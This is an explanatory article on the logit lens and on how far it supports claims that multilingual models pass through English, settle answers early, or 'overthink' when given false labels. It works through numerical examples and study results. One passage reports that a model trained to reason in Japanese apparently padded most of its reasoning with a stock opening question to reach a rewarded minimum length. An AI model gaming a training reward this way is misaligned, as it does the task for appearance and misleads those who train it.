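# How robust are research claims that rest on logit lens readouts of language models

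## What the logit lens does and what a claim built on it assumes

The logit lens is a technique for inspecting the intermediate steps of a language model's computation. A language model predicts the next word in many successive steps, called layers, and normally converts only the last layer's result into words. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the middle layers, which produces a ranked list of words for each one. Researchers have used these lists to argue that multilingual models pass through English on the way to an answer in another language, that models settle on answers well before the last layer, and that they sometimes reach a right answer and then lose it. All three claims are about what a model computes, but the evidence is a list of words produced by the conversion, so how well the list supports the claim depends on how the conversion works.

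A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, known as the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector after any layer is the starting vector plus all the updates made so far.

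After the last layer the model rescales the vector to a standard size (normalization) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, written $W_U$. The matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary, and the product is one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The logit lens does exactly this to the vector $h$ from a middle layer:

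$$\text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h))$$

The formula includes normalization because training fits the unembedding to normalized vectors from the final layer, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) explains. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) write the model's true output as the middle vector plus the sum of all later updates, normalized and unembedded. The logit lens sets that sum to zero, so its readout is the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing. They point out that zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, because if the later layers add something substantial on average, the lens gives the unembedding a vector unlike any it handled in training.

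### A worked example

Suppose a model's residual stream has two numbers and its vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding rows (2, 0) for "cat", (1, 0) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "car". The second number in each row is zero, so the second number in the residual stream doesn't affect any token's score.

Suppose the vector at a middle layer is (1, 3). A common form of normalization divides by the root mean square of the entries, here √5 or about 2.24, which gives (0.447, 1.342). The scores for "cat", "dog" and "car" are then 0.894, 0.447 and −0.447, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.526, 0.336 and 0.138. The vector (1, −3) has the same root mean square and the same first entry, so its readout is identical.

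An additional layer then subtracts the second number from the first, turning (1, 3) into (−2, 3) and (1, −3) into (4, −3).

| Middle vector | Logit lens readout (cat / dog / car) | Output after the later layer (cat / dog / car) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.526 / 0.336 / 0.138 | 0.073 / 0.160 / 0.767 |
| (1, −3) | 0.526 / 0.336 / 0.138 | 0.737 / 0.238 / 0.025 |
| (1, 0) | 0.795 / 0.193 / 0.011 | 0.795 / 0.193 / 0.011 |

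One of the two vectors with matching readouts ends in "car" and the other in "cat". The number that decides between them was already in the vectors, but the readouts didn't show it. The second number never changes the order of the tokens in a readout, but it does change the confidence, because normalization shrinks a larger vector more. In the row for (1, 0), which lacks the 3, "cat" rises from 53 to 80 percent.

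Real unembeddings have directions much like this. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) ranked the directions of the residual stream in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by how strongly the unembedding responds to them. In the 768-dimensional version, the response drops close to zero at around the 755th direction. Some neurons write almost entirely into the remaining directions, which lengthens the vector but barely changes the scores, as the 3 does above. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tested the effect of removing individual directions of this kind. Some removals changed the spread of the output probabilities far more than removing a random direction did, but others had a negligible effect.

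*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) used the term "dark" for the part of the residual stream that the unembedding largely ignores, and raised the possibility that models store long-range information there without affecting the next prediction. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*. They defined the dark part as the 5 percent of directions to which the unembedding responds least, which came to 205 directions in the two models they studied most closely. They gave the models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, a pattern that models normally copy almost perfectly, and swapped the dark parts between different sequences over four consecutive layers. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell nearly to zero when the swap began anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. As a control, they swapped other directions, chosen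 to damage the prediction of ordinary text equally, and copying remained mostly intact.

They found the same split with natural language. Given passages that contradict real-world facts, Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer on 88 percent of questions in one dataset. Scrambling the dark parts in layers 20 to 23 cut this to 22 percent, compared with 81 percent for the control, while results on yes-or-no questions that the model answers from memory hardly changed. In Llama-3.1-8B the drop was only from 83 to 65 percent, so the size of the effect varies considerably between models. Still, a model can depend heavily on information that barely appears in a logit lens readout, so a word's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding information.

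### GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, in which nostalgebraist applied the final decoding step to every layer of the largest GPT-2. That model has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave guesses of roughly the right kind, then better ones, often close to the final distribution long before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess partway through the layers was "oreceptor", and the correct "oregressive" came only later. After "model with 175", the middle layers favoured "million" and the model's final top guess was a comma, while the text continued with "billion".

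In the post, nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method extracts some of the information in the activations and presumably misses the rest. One example suggests what it misses. In a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word appeared in the readouts only in the very last layers. The model had evidently kept enough information about the first "plasma" to copy it. In an addendum, nostalgebraist checked how the input tokens ranked in later layers. They often ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is too low for any list of top guesses but high for a vocabulary of some 50,000.

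As nostalgebraist noted, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but have each layer rotate the vector before doing anything else. No information would be lost, but the logit lens readouts would be gibberish. Two features of GPT-2 make this unlikely. Its layers add to the vector, so keeping the same coordinates is easier to learn than changing them, and a standard training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither feature guarantees that the logit lens will work on other models.

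When nostalgebraist extended the analysis in 2021 to GPT-Neo, a family of open models in the style of GPT-2, the plain lens failed to extract useful information. A variant that keeps the model's last layer in the decoder helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues show that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. They obtained sensible predictions from the same model's earlier layers with their tuned lens, which adds a trained map for each layer, fitted to reproduce the model's final prediction. The vectors in those layers therefore held information about the next token, but in a form that the unembedding could not decode directly. Belrose and colleagues also report that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token.

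### What a claim takes for granted

When a word tops the logit lens readout at layer 20, concluding that the model is computing the corresponding concept at that layer requires three assumptions, which can fail independently.

**Shared coordinates.** Using the lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one. This fails obviously in GPT-Neo, but milder failures are more troublesome because the output still looks like words. Belrose and colleagues measured the statistics of the residual stream across the layers of Pythia 12B and found that they differ steadily more as the distance between layers grows. They also found that the lens systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does, averaged over a whole dataset. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small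 and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. Anyone who reports that a certain class of words dominates the middle layers therefore has to rule out that the lens gives those words extra probability regardless of the text.

**Single-token names.** A logit lens readout can only consist of entries in the model's vocabulary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. If only "photo" shows up, nobody can tell which concept it represents. They raise this against the Jacobian lens, a newer method that decodes a vector by its average effect on present and later outputs, but it applies equally to the logit lens. Some concepts may have no word at all. The vocabulary also matters for claims about language, because a concept that belongs to no particular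 language would still have to appear as some token, and nostalgebraist described GPT-2's tokens as mostly English words. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) avoided the problem with artificial tasks in which every correct intermediate state corresponds to a vocabulary item, so that its probability can be measured directly, but studies of natural text can rarely do this.

The logit lens measures only whether a word can be decoded from a vector, and even a correctly decoded word may have no effect on later computation. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for explaining such methods to non-experts, makes the related point that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10.

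### Interventions and the three tests

Researchers find out what a model uses by changing something inside it and watching the output. Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another, say from a prompt about France into one about Japan, to see whether the answer changes. Ablation removes a component or a direction to see what depends on it. Steering adds a chosen direction to an internal vector to shift the model's behaviour in a particular way.

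These methods give causal evidence, but they can also mislead. If ablation changes nothing, the model may hold the same information elsewhere or compute the answer another way. If steering works, it may have worked through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use. Almost any large enough disturbance will damage the output, so the matched control in the experiments of Kuleshova and colleagues is very important.

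With these tools, one can put three tests to a finding from the logit lens.

Trying another decoder tests whether a pattern depends on the logit lens's assumption that intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the final layer. If the pattern vanishes once a decoder corrects for drift between layers, it may have been an artifact of the mismatch. But the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it may show the final answer early and hide an intermediate step. Its failure to show such a step is therefore weaker evidence against the step than it seems.

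*Does changing the decoded content change the output as predicted?* This question tests whether the model uses the decoded content. Belrose and colleagues set a suitable standard when they tested their own lens. If a change to the vector doubles the probability of "dog" in the readout, the model's output should change in a similar way. A change that only makes the model perform worse does not meet this standard.

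*Can the later layers be dropped without loss?* Early exit tests this by stopping the computation at a middle layer and using the readout as the output. In the worked example, (1, 0) passes perfectly, (1, −3) gives the right top token with the wrong confidence, and (1, 3) gives the wrong token.

Different claims imply different results for the early-exit test. If a model's answer is fixed by the middle layers, stopping there should barely reduce accuracy. If right answers form early and later layers replace them with wrong ones, stopping early should raise accuracy. If a multilingual model passes through an English stage, stopping at that stage should produce output in the wrong language, because the later layers would still have to turn the English content into the language of the answer.

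## Readout studies of multilingual models: English words in the middle layers

The claim that multilingual models use English as an intermediate language comes mainly from *Do Llamas Work in English?* by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024). The idea is older than their paper, which cites a 2023 news story that described a chatbot as thinking in English and translating into Estonian at the last moment, but they knew of no earlier study that had tested it.

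The tests used Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. English makes up 89.7 percent of the training text and Chinese only 0.13 percent. But the corpus has two trillion tokens, so the models still saw 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese, and they can translate into Chinese reasonably well.

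### Assigning a language to a token

Many tokens in a readout belong to more than one language. "An", for example, occurs in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by writing prompts with one obvious next word and choosing words that are a single token in both Chinese and English. The probability of Chinese at a given layer is then the probability of the correct Chinese token, and the probability of English is that of its translation. The two don't have to add up to one, because other tokens also have some probability.

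The researchers used three kinds of prompt. A translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), and stops where the Chinese word should come. A repetition prompt has the same layout but asks the model to repeat a Chinese word. A cloze prompt gives two solved examples, then a description with the word blanked out, such as a description of something often given as a gift and found in gardens. In every case, they read the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces its answer. They decided against the tuned lens because a decoder trained to reproduce the Chinese output would tend to remove the English signal they were looking for.

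After "fleur", the middle layers of the 7B model decode to "flower", although the prompt contains no English. The last layer correctly ranks 花 first. Averages over 353 translation prompts and 139 cloze prompts show the same order, English before Chinese, at all three model sizes. Neither word gets noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rises steeply and then declines, while the Chinese word's grows slowly, overtakes it and jumps in the last five layers. In the translation task, the word in the input language has zero probability throughout. Mistral-7B, which is outside the Llama family, gives similar results.

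### The three phases and token energy

Wendler and colleagues used two further measurements, entropy and token energy, to divide the 70B model's layers into three phases when it translates into Chinese. Entropy measures how widely the readout spreads its probability. It is about 15 bits for an even spread over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens and 1 bit for an even split between two tokens. Token energy measures how closely the vector lines up with the rows of the unembedding.

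| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

To compute token energy, take the cosine of the angle between the vector $h$ and each token's row $u_t$, square it, and average over the vocabulary. Then divide by the same average for the rows among themselves:

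$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean of } \cos^2(h, u_t) \text{ over tokens } t}{\text{mean of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t) \text{ over pairs of tokens}}$$

An energy of 100 percent means that the vector is as close to the tokens as a typical token is to the others. If the energy is zero, the vector is perpendicular to every token, so all the scores are zero and the logit lens can't distinguish between tokens. The figures in the table are for $E$, not $E^2$, so 20 percent means that the average squared cosine is 4 percent of a typical token's.

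In the two-number model from the worked example, all three token rows lie along the first axis, so $E^2$ is exactly the share of the vector's squared length that affects the token scores. The vector (1, 3) has an $E^2$ of 1/10 and therefore an energy of 32 percent. For an energy of 20 percent, the second number would have to be almost five times the first. Llama-2's token rows extend into all 8,192 dimensions of the residual stream, so $E^2$ isn't exactly that share, but there too, most of the vector in the first 70 layers points in directions that hardly affect the token scores.

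A readout can be confident, with an entropy of only 1 or 2 bits, while token energy stays this low, because token energy is an average over 32,000 tokens. A vector can point clearly towards a handful of them while remaining nearly perpendicular to the rest. The confident readout of "flower" in the middle layers therefore comes from a fairly small part of the model's representation at that position.

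### Concepts closer to English

Wendler and colleagues interpreted English as a pivot for Llama-2 only in a semantic sense, meaning that the model works in concepts that lean towards English. They did not conclude that it translates into English and back. On their account, the first of three phases puts together word pieces and larger units of meaning. The second works in an abstract "concept space", where a vector represents an idea, such as that of a flower, along with context and the target language. English tokens lie closer to these concept vectors than Chinese tokens do, because the model saw much more English in training. The third phase turns the concept into a word of the target language and drops information not needed to predict the next token.

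A simple calculation shows how a concept can look like an English word. Suppose the residual stream has one direction for the concept of a flower and another for language, with positive values for English and negative values for Chinese. The unembedding row is (2, 1) for "flower" and (1, −1) for 花, and the calculation omits normalization.

| Vector (concept, language) | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 | Readout ("flower" / 花) |
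|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | 95% / 5% |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 95% / 5% |
| (3, −3) | 3 | 6 | 5% / 95% |

The vector (3, 0) has no language component, yet its readout is 95 percent English because the English row has a larger concept component. If later layers move it to (3, −3), the readout changes from English to Chinese, even though the vector never had an English component. The vector (1, 1) has an English component but gives the same readout as (3, 0). So the rise and fall of English in the logit lens is consistent with both the concept account and literal translation.

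The low token energy gives the concept account real but limited support, because it leaves much of the vector free for information that isn't a word. The English word could still occupy the small part visible to the logit lens while the rest encodes other things, such as the sentence in progress. The readouts also come only from the last position in the prompt, so they don't show whether the model translated the French words into English as it processed them, which a model that works entirely in English would have to do.

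The popular version of the finding is simpler. *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, a press release from EPFL, where Wendler and colleagues work, opens by saying that models trained mainly on English "seem to use English internally". Later in the release, Robert West, who heads the group, says more carefully that the model represents concepts in a way that resembles English words. The simpler version also appears in later research papers. In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) include a diagram that summarises the earlier result as "Always in English". In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe the idea that language models may "think" in English as a widespread assumption, and say that newer results challenge it.

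### Copying a word

The repetition task is awkward for the concept account, because copying a word doesn't require knowing what it means. In most of the languages, the English word still rose first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model has to understand the prompt to recognize that the task is copying, and that this understanding happens in concept space. But the English stage was weaker than in the other tasks, and for Chinese, the Chinese word rose together with the English one or faster.

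They offer tokenization as a possible reason. In the repetition task, all 139 Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 31 of 56 French words, 45 of 104 German words and 15 of 115 Russian words. If a language has its own token for a word, the model may be able to copy the token directly without going through English.

A result in their appendix fits badly with this explanation. Only 1 of 99 Estonian words was a single token, so the English stage should have been strong. But in the copying task Estonian behaved most like Chinese, and its probability exceeded that of English by the middle layers. In the translation task, Estonian showed the usual English stage. Something other than the number of tokens per word must matter as well. Readouts are also a particularly poor guide to copying, at least in some models. Kuleshova and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B depends for its copying on directions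 that the unembedding barely reads.

The measurement also depends on how many tokens a word is split into. For words that Llama-2 splits, Wendler and colleagues added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. "Flower" can begin with "f", "fl" or "flow", so a readout of "f" counts towards English. They removed words that share their first token with the English version, which prevents the worst confusion between languages. The French, German and Russian curves still partly measure the beginnings of words, and the Chinese results are the cleanest.

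### Models trained on more Japanese or Chinese

If English dominates the middle layers because it dominates the training data, models trained on a different mix of languages should give different readouts. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three 13B models with 40 layers each: Llama-2; Swallow, a version of Llama-2 trained further, mostly on Japanese; and LLM-jp, trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

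| Model | Training text | Vocabulary | Middle layers, answer in Japanese | Middle layers, answer in French or Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | 32,000 | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | 43,176 | English and Japanese | both, with English generally higher |
| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | 96,867 | mainly Japanese | English higher for French, Japanese higher for Chinese |

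LLM-jp's middle-layer readouts depended on the language of the answer. Of the model's two main languages, English and Japanese, the one closer to the target language was more prominent. English and French share a script and many words, as do Japanese and Chinese. Swallow had one exception to this pattern. In translation between French and Chinese, Japanese was more prominent when the answer was in French than when it was in Chinese, the opposite of what similarity would predict.

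The 2025 version of the study added Chinese, French and Arabic. It used two specialized models per language, one trained further from an English-centred model and one that learned several languages from the start. On cloze tasks in their own language, most models of the first type still relied mainly on English, while the second type mainly used their own language, with very little English. The French model Lucie was an exception and sometimes gave English words more probability. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to English words on their list that also exist in French. When models of the second type translated, Zhong and colleagues often saw the probability move from a language close to the source to one close to the target and then to the target itself, which they call a "Probabilistic Cascade".

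Training on Japanese changes a model's unembedding as well as its layers, so a more Japanese readout from the middle layers doesn't by itself show that the model computes in Japanese. In the calculation above, suppose that further training changes the row for 花 from (1, −1) to (2, −1) and leaves the middle vector at (3, 0). The scores are then 6 and 6, and the readout goes from 95 percent English to an even split between the two languages, although the middle layers haven't changed. Swallow also has about 11,000 more vocabulary entries than Llama-2. Decoding Swallow's middle layers with Llama-2's original unembedding would help separate a change in the computation from a change in the unembedding.

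Zhong and colleagues also measured words differently from Wendler and colleagues. For a word of several tokens, they read off the probability of the first token, fed the correct token into the model, read off the probability of the next, and multiplied the results. This method covers whole words, but it lowers the scores of languages that need more tokens per word. A three-token word whose tokens each have a probability of 50 percent scores 12.5 percent, while a single-token English word with the same token probability scores 50 percent. This could partly explain why Japanese is nearly absent from Llama-2's middle layers.

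Zhong and colleagues also found that the answer itself, as well as its language, can change between layers. They asked the models in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan, which is April. Llama-2's middle layers favoured September, the usual month in the United States, and April appeared only in the later layers, where Japanese became dominant. In Swallow's readouts "nine" appeared once, in layer 36, and LLM-jp did not show the problem. If the middle layers had already held the final answer and it only needed translating into Japanese, the month would have stayed the same.

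The 2025 version used 49 such questions for each language. The models first answered each question with the country named, which gave a Japanese and an American reference answer, and then with "our country" in place of the name. When the questions were in Japanese, Llama-2 gave the American answers more probability through most of the middle layers, while the two Japanese models favoured the Japanese answers from the early layers on. Asked for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 answered "English". These examples suggest that the English-language bias can affect what the model answers, but 49 questions is a small set and the models compared differ in much more than their middle layers.

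### Aya-23, Qwen and disagreements between studies

Cohere's Aya-23 covers 23 languages and was trained on a more balanced mix of languages. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, compared the 8B version with Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama-2 model further trained on Chinese. They used 54 translation tasks in 13 languages and added up the probabilities of synonyms. In translation from English to Chinese, layers 20 to 27 of Aya-23 gave noticeable probability to several languages, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target, though English still had the highest probability. In Llama 3.1, English dominated until the last layers, and in Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese dominated most layers.

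The source language in this example is English, so some of the English in the readouts could be the word from the prompt. The French-to-Chinese prompts of Wendler and colleagues rule this out, so they are a better test for an English stage. Across all 54 tasks, Trinley and colleagues report significant differences between Aya-23 and Llama 3.1 for 8 of the 13 languages, although they name only seven. In all three models, the readouts depended more on the output language than on the input language. They describe the evidence for multilingual processing in Aya-23 as partial, because English remained significantly more probable.

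Results for the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, conflict more directly. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found no English in the middle layers of Qwen1.5. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) examined Qwen2.5 and found that English was the most consistently decoded language in almost every condition, even for questions in Japanese. The studies differ in method as well as in model generation. The later study ran an automatic language identifier on single decoded tokens, which are hard to classify. It also padded the questions with long, distracting passages, and Qwen2.5 got almost none of the Japanese questions right, so the readouts for those questions come from a model that was failing at the task.

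*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* mainly tested whether keeping to one latent language correlates with better answers. On questions about geography and culture, the correlation between the paper's inconsistency score and accuracy ranged from −0.97 to 0.98 depending on the model and the languages, with each correlation calculated from only five data points. A consistent latent language was evidently not necessary for good performance. If the decoded language reflected something the model depends on, one would expect the correlation to vary less, but the variation could also come from the score or the small samples.

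*OpenSeal* (2026) used the Chinese cloze task to follow two 7B models through training. One was trained only on parallel texts, meaning texts paired with their translations, and the other on general multilingual data. At every stage of training, both had a pronounced English phase around layer 24, and Chinese took over in deeper layers. English was generally weaker in the model trained on general multilingual data, especially in layers 30 and 31. So the type of multilingual data can affect the strength of the English phase without removing it.

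*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measured the probability of English function words (grammatical words like "the" and "of") instead of the English translation of the answer. In translation from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, their total probability rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. The concept account explains why "flower" would appear on the way to 花, but it explains "the" less well, because "the" barely expresses a concept. The study interprets the rise as a general default towards English and other well-resourced languages in the Latin script, and its patching experiments support this reading. Wendler and colleagues had seen a hint of this when they mapped readouts of the 70B model in two dimensions and the paths ran through a whole cluster of English tokens before reaching the Chinese ones.

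### A model that reasons in Japanese

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, usually in English. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained a model called CAT-Thinking to reason in Japanese. Jinnai started from a newer Swallow model than the one above, which adds the Japanese training to Qwen-3-8B instead of Llama-2. CAT-Thinking wrote its reasoning in Japanese on every benchmark, including those with English questions, where Swallow mostly reasoned in English.

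Jinnai then compared the two models' readouts at the first token of the reasoning. They were close in the middle layers, where CAT-Thinking's score for non-English tokens (maximum about 1) differed from Swallow's by between −0.10 and +0.03, depending on the benchmark. In the last six layers, CAT-Thinking scored 0.34 to 0.57 higher. Two models can therefore have similar readouts for most of their depth and still write in different languages. Jinnai describes the switch as more than a surface-level effect, but these numbers fit a late change better.

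The position of the measurement also matters. CAT-Thinking opened 84.8 percent of its reasoning with a stock question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem, probably because this was an easy way to reach the minimum length that its training rewarded. A readout at the first token mostly captures the start of this question and may reveal little about the language in which the model works through a problem. The stock question can't fully explain the gap in the late layers, because the gap also appears on the coding benchmark HumanEval, where only 31 percent of the reasoning opened this way. But at the last layer the readout is the model's output, so a model that always writes Japanese has to score close to 1 there.

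Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so Jinnai could not separate their tokens and counted non-English tokens instead. In one example inspected by hand, CAT-Thinking's tokens looked mostly Japanese from the early layers, while Qwen-3 and Swallow showed a lot of Chinese. Jinnai calls the logit lens results suggestive, not causal.

### What the readouts leave open

There is solid evidence that when English-centred models do simple word tasks, the logit lens often shows English versions of the answer in the middle layers before the answer itself appears. Three explanations remain possible. The model may represent the English word and then translate it, it may represent a concept close to the English word, or the unembedding may favour English tokens for reasons that have little to do with the model's intermediate steps. The last explanation needs to be tested separately, because Belrose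 and colleagues found that the lens can strongly favour some tokens regardless of the text. Differences in the lengths of the token vectors could contribute to such a bias. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares several rival estimators of the latent language.

All of the explanations predict the variation with training data, so it isn't evidence for one over another. More Japanese text could teach a model to use Japanese words internally, move its concepts closer to Japanese, or change how the unembedding scores Japanese tokens. A readout also doesn't show whether the later layers use the part of the vector that decodes to English. Patching and steering experiments across languages can test that.

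## Readout studies of early answers and overthinking

The other two claims built on the logit lens are that a model's next-word prediction often stops changing well before the last layer, and that a model sometimes reaches the right answer in its middle layers but loses it later. Researchers call the second pattern overthinking, although it is unrelated to long written reasoning.

### Prompts with false labels

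The evidence for overthinking in language models starts with *Overthinking the Truth* by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023). They gave models a list of labelled examples, called demonstrations, followed by a new item to classify. They either labelled every example correctly or rotated the labels so that every item in a class had the same wrong one. In a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals, for instance, every plant might have the label "sport" before the model had to classify "beet".

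They tested 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, three of them tuned to follow instructions. Besides the toy data, they used 14 datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. With 40 demonstrations, the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 points lower with false labels than with correct ones, and 15 points lower with random labels. GPT-J increasingly chose the specific wrong label that followed from the rotation, so its errors were not simply random.

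Halawi and colleagues scored each layer by decoding the vector at the end of the prompt and comparing the probabilities of the labels. Because models often favour one label whatever the input, they corrected for this bias. With two classes, a readout counts as correct if the right label's probability is above its own median over the dataset. If "negative" has a median of 20 percent at some layer, a negative review that raises it to 30 percent counts as correct, even though "positive" still has 70 percent. This calibrated accuracy therefore measures how well a layer separates the classes, and a layer can score well without giving the right label the highest probability. Without the correction, GPT-J's early layers gave noisier results, but its accuracy still fell in the late layers on most datasets.

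In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and false labels, then it rose with correct labels and fell with false ones. Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the point where the gap between the two accuracies first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this was between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets.

They also measured accuracy with false labels after zeroing the outputs of various late components. The figures are percentages averaged over the 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5.

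| Model | Late components start after | Full model | Late attention zeroed | Late feed-forward networks zeroed | All late layers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | layer 30 of 48 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-J | layer 16 of 28 | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | layer 32 of 44 | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

The last column is the same as a logit lens readout at the cut, because the lens also sets all later updates to zero. Stopping early gained GPT-J 10 points, GPT2-XL less than 3 and GPT-NeoX less than 1, which is within the error. Among the other models, Llama-2-7B did better when stopped at layer 19 on every dataset, while four Pythia models did better when stopped early on 11 or 12 of 16. The best place to stop varied from layer 5 to layer 16 among the Pythia models, and choosing it after seeing the curves would bias the comparison in favor of stopping early.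 The wording of the prompt also mattered, since only 10 of 15 formats for one sentiment dataset produced a curve that rose and then declined.

Even in GPT-J, the late layers account for less than half of the harm from false labels. With correct labels, its accuracy at layer 16 was 64.0 percent, so false labels had already lowered accuracy by 16 of the eventual 28 points at that layer.

### Heads that copy false labels

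Attention consists of many separate heads, each of which chooses which earlier tokens to draw information from. In GPT-J, zeroing only the late heads helped as much as dropping the late layers entirely, while zeroing the late feed-forward networks did almost nothing. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for heads that copy false labels. For a query $x$ and demonstrations with labels $y_i$, they scored each head by

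$$\text{PM} = \sum_{\text{same class}} \text{Att}(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{\text{other classes}} \text{Att}(x, y_i)$$

where Att is the attention from the query to a label and $K$ is the number of possible labels. With three labels, a head that gives 0.6 of its attention to labels after items of the query's own class, and 0.2 to the other labels, scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. Scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers.

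Using only the toy dataset, they selected GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1 percent of the total, and zeroed them. On the 14 other datasets, the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and false labels shrank by an average of 38.9 percent. Accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points, so most of the improvement came from better answers to the misleading prompts. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. When the demonstrations had random labels, removing the selected heads closed 31 percent of the gap, while removing random heads widened it by 19 percent.

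The result was less consistent on individual datasets. In a test where half the labels were false, removing the selected heads slightly widened the gap on the hate-speech dataset Ethos, while removing random heads slightly narrowed it. But the five heads do act in the expected direction. On the toy data, they raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while the difference for sets of random heads averaged −0.04.

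Zeroing all the late heads closes about 40 percent of GPT-J's gap, as calculated from the table and the matching figures for correct labels. Five heads therefore seem to account for nearly all of the late attention effect. About 60 percent of the gap remains, and Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some components. They also note that zeroing a head can put the model into states that never occur in normal use, which could lower accuracy by itself.

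*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly found that when the correct label was missing from the prompt, suppressing the copying heads raised accuracy, since the only labels they could copy were wrong.

### A changed answer or changed coordinates

A fall in decoded accuracy at the late layers could mean that the model changed its answer, or that these layers use different coordinates from the middle ones. The last layer's readout is the model's actual output, so different coordinates could explain the fall only by making the middle layers look too accurate. That is unlikely here, because a coordinate mismatch usually makes information harder to decode, and the calibration removes any constant preference for one label. A mismatch could still distort the shape of the accuracy curve and the apparent position of the critical layer.

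The head ablation provides evidence that doesn't depend on the lens, because Halawi and colleagues scored the model's real output after removing the heads. The improvement shows that GPT-J's wrong answers come partly from late attention to false labels. In GPT-NeoX, however, zeroing all the late heads produced no gain, so the causal evidence doesn't extend to every model with a falling curve.

The ablation also doesn't show whether the model had already adopted the right answer. At layer 16, the vector might represent that a review is positive without representing that "positive" is the word to output. The late heads would then supply a label for the first time instead of replacing one. This reading is consistent with a test in which Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", and accuracy in the middle layers no longer exceeded chance. Middle layers that represent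 sentiment would produce this result, because "positive" is a name for a sentiment and "A" isn't. They use the same result to argue that the model does more than learn new names for the classes.

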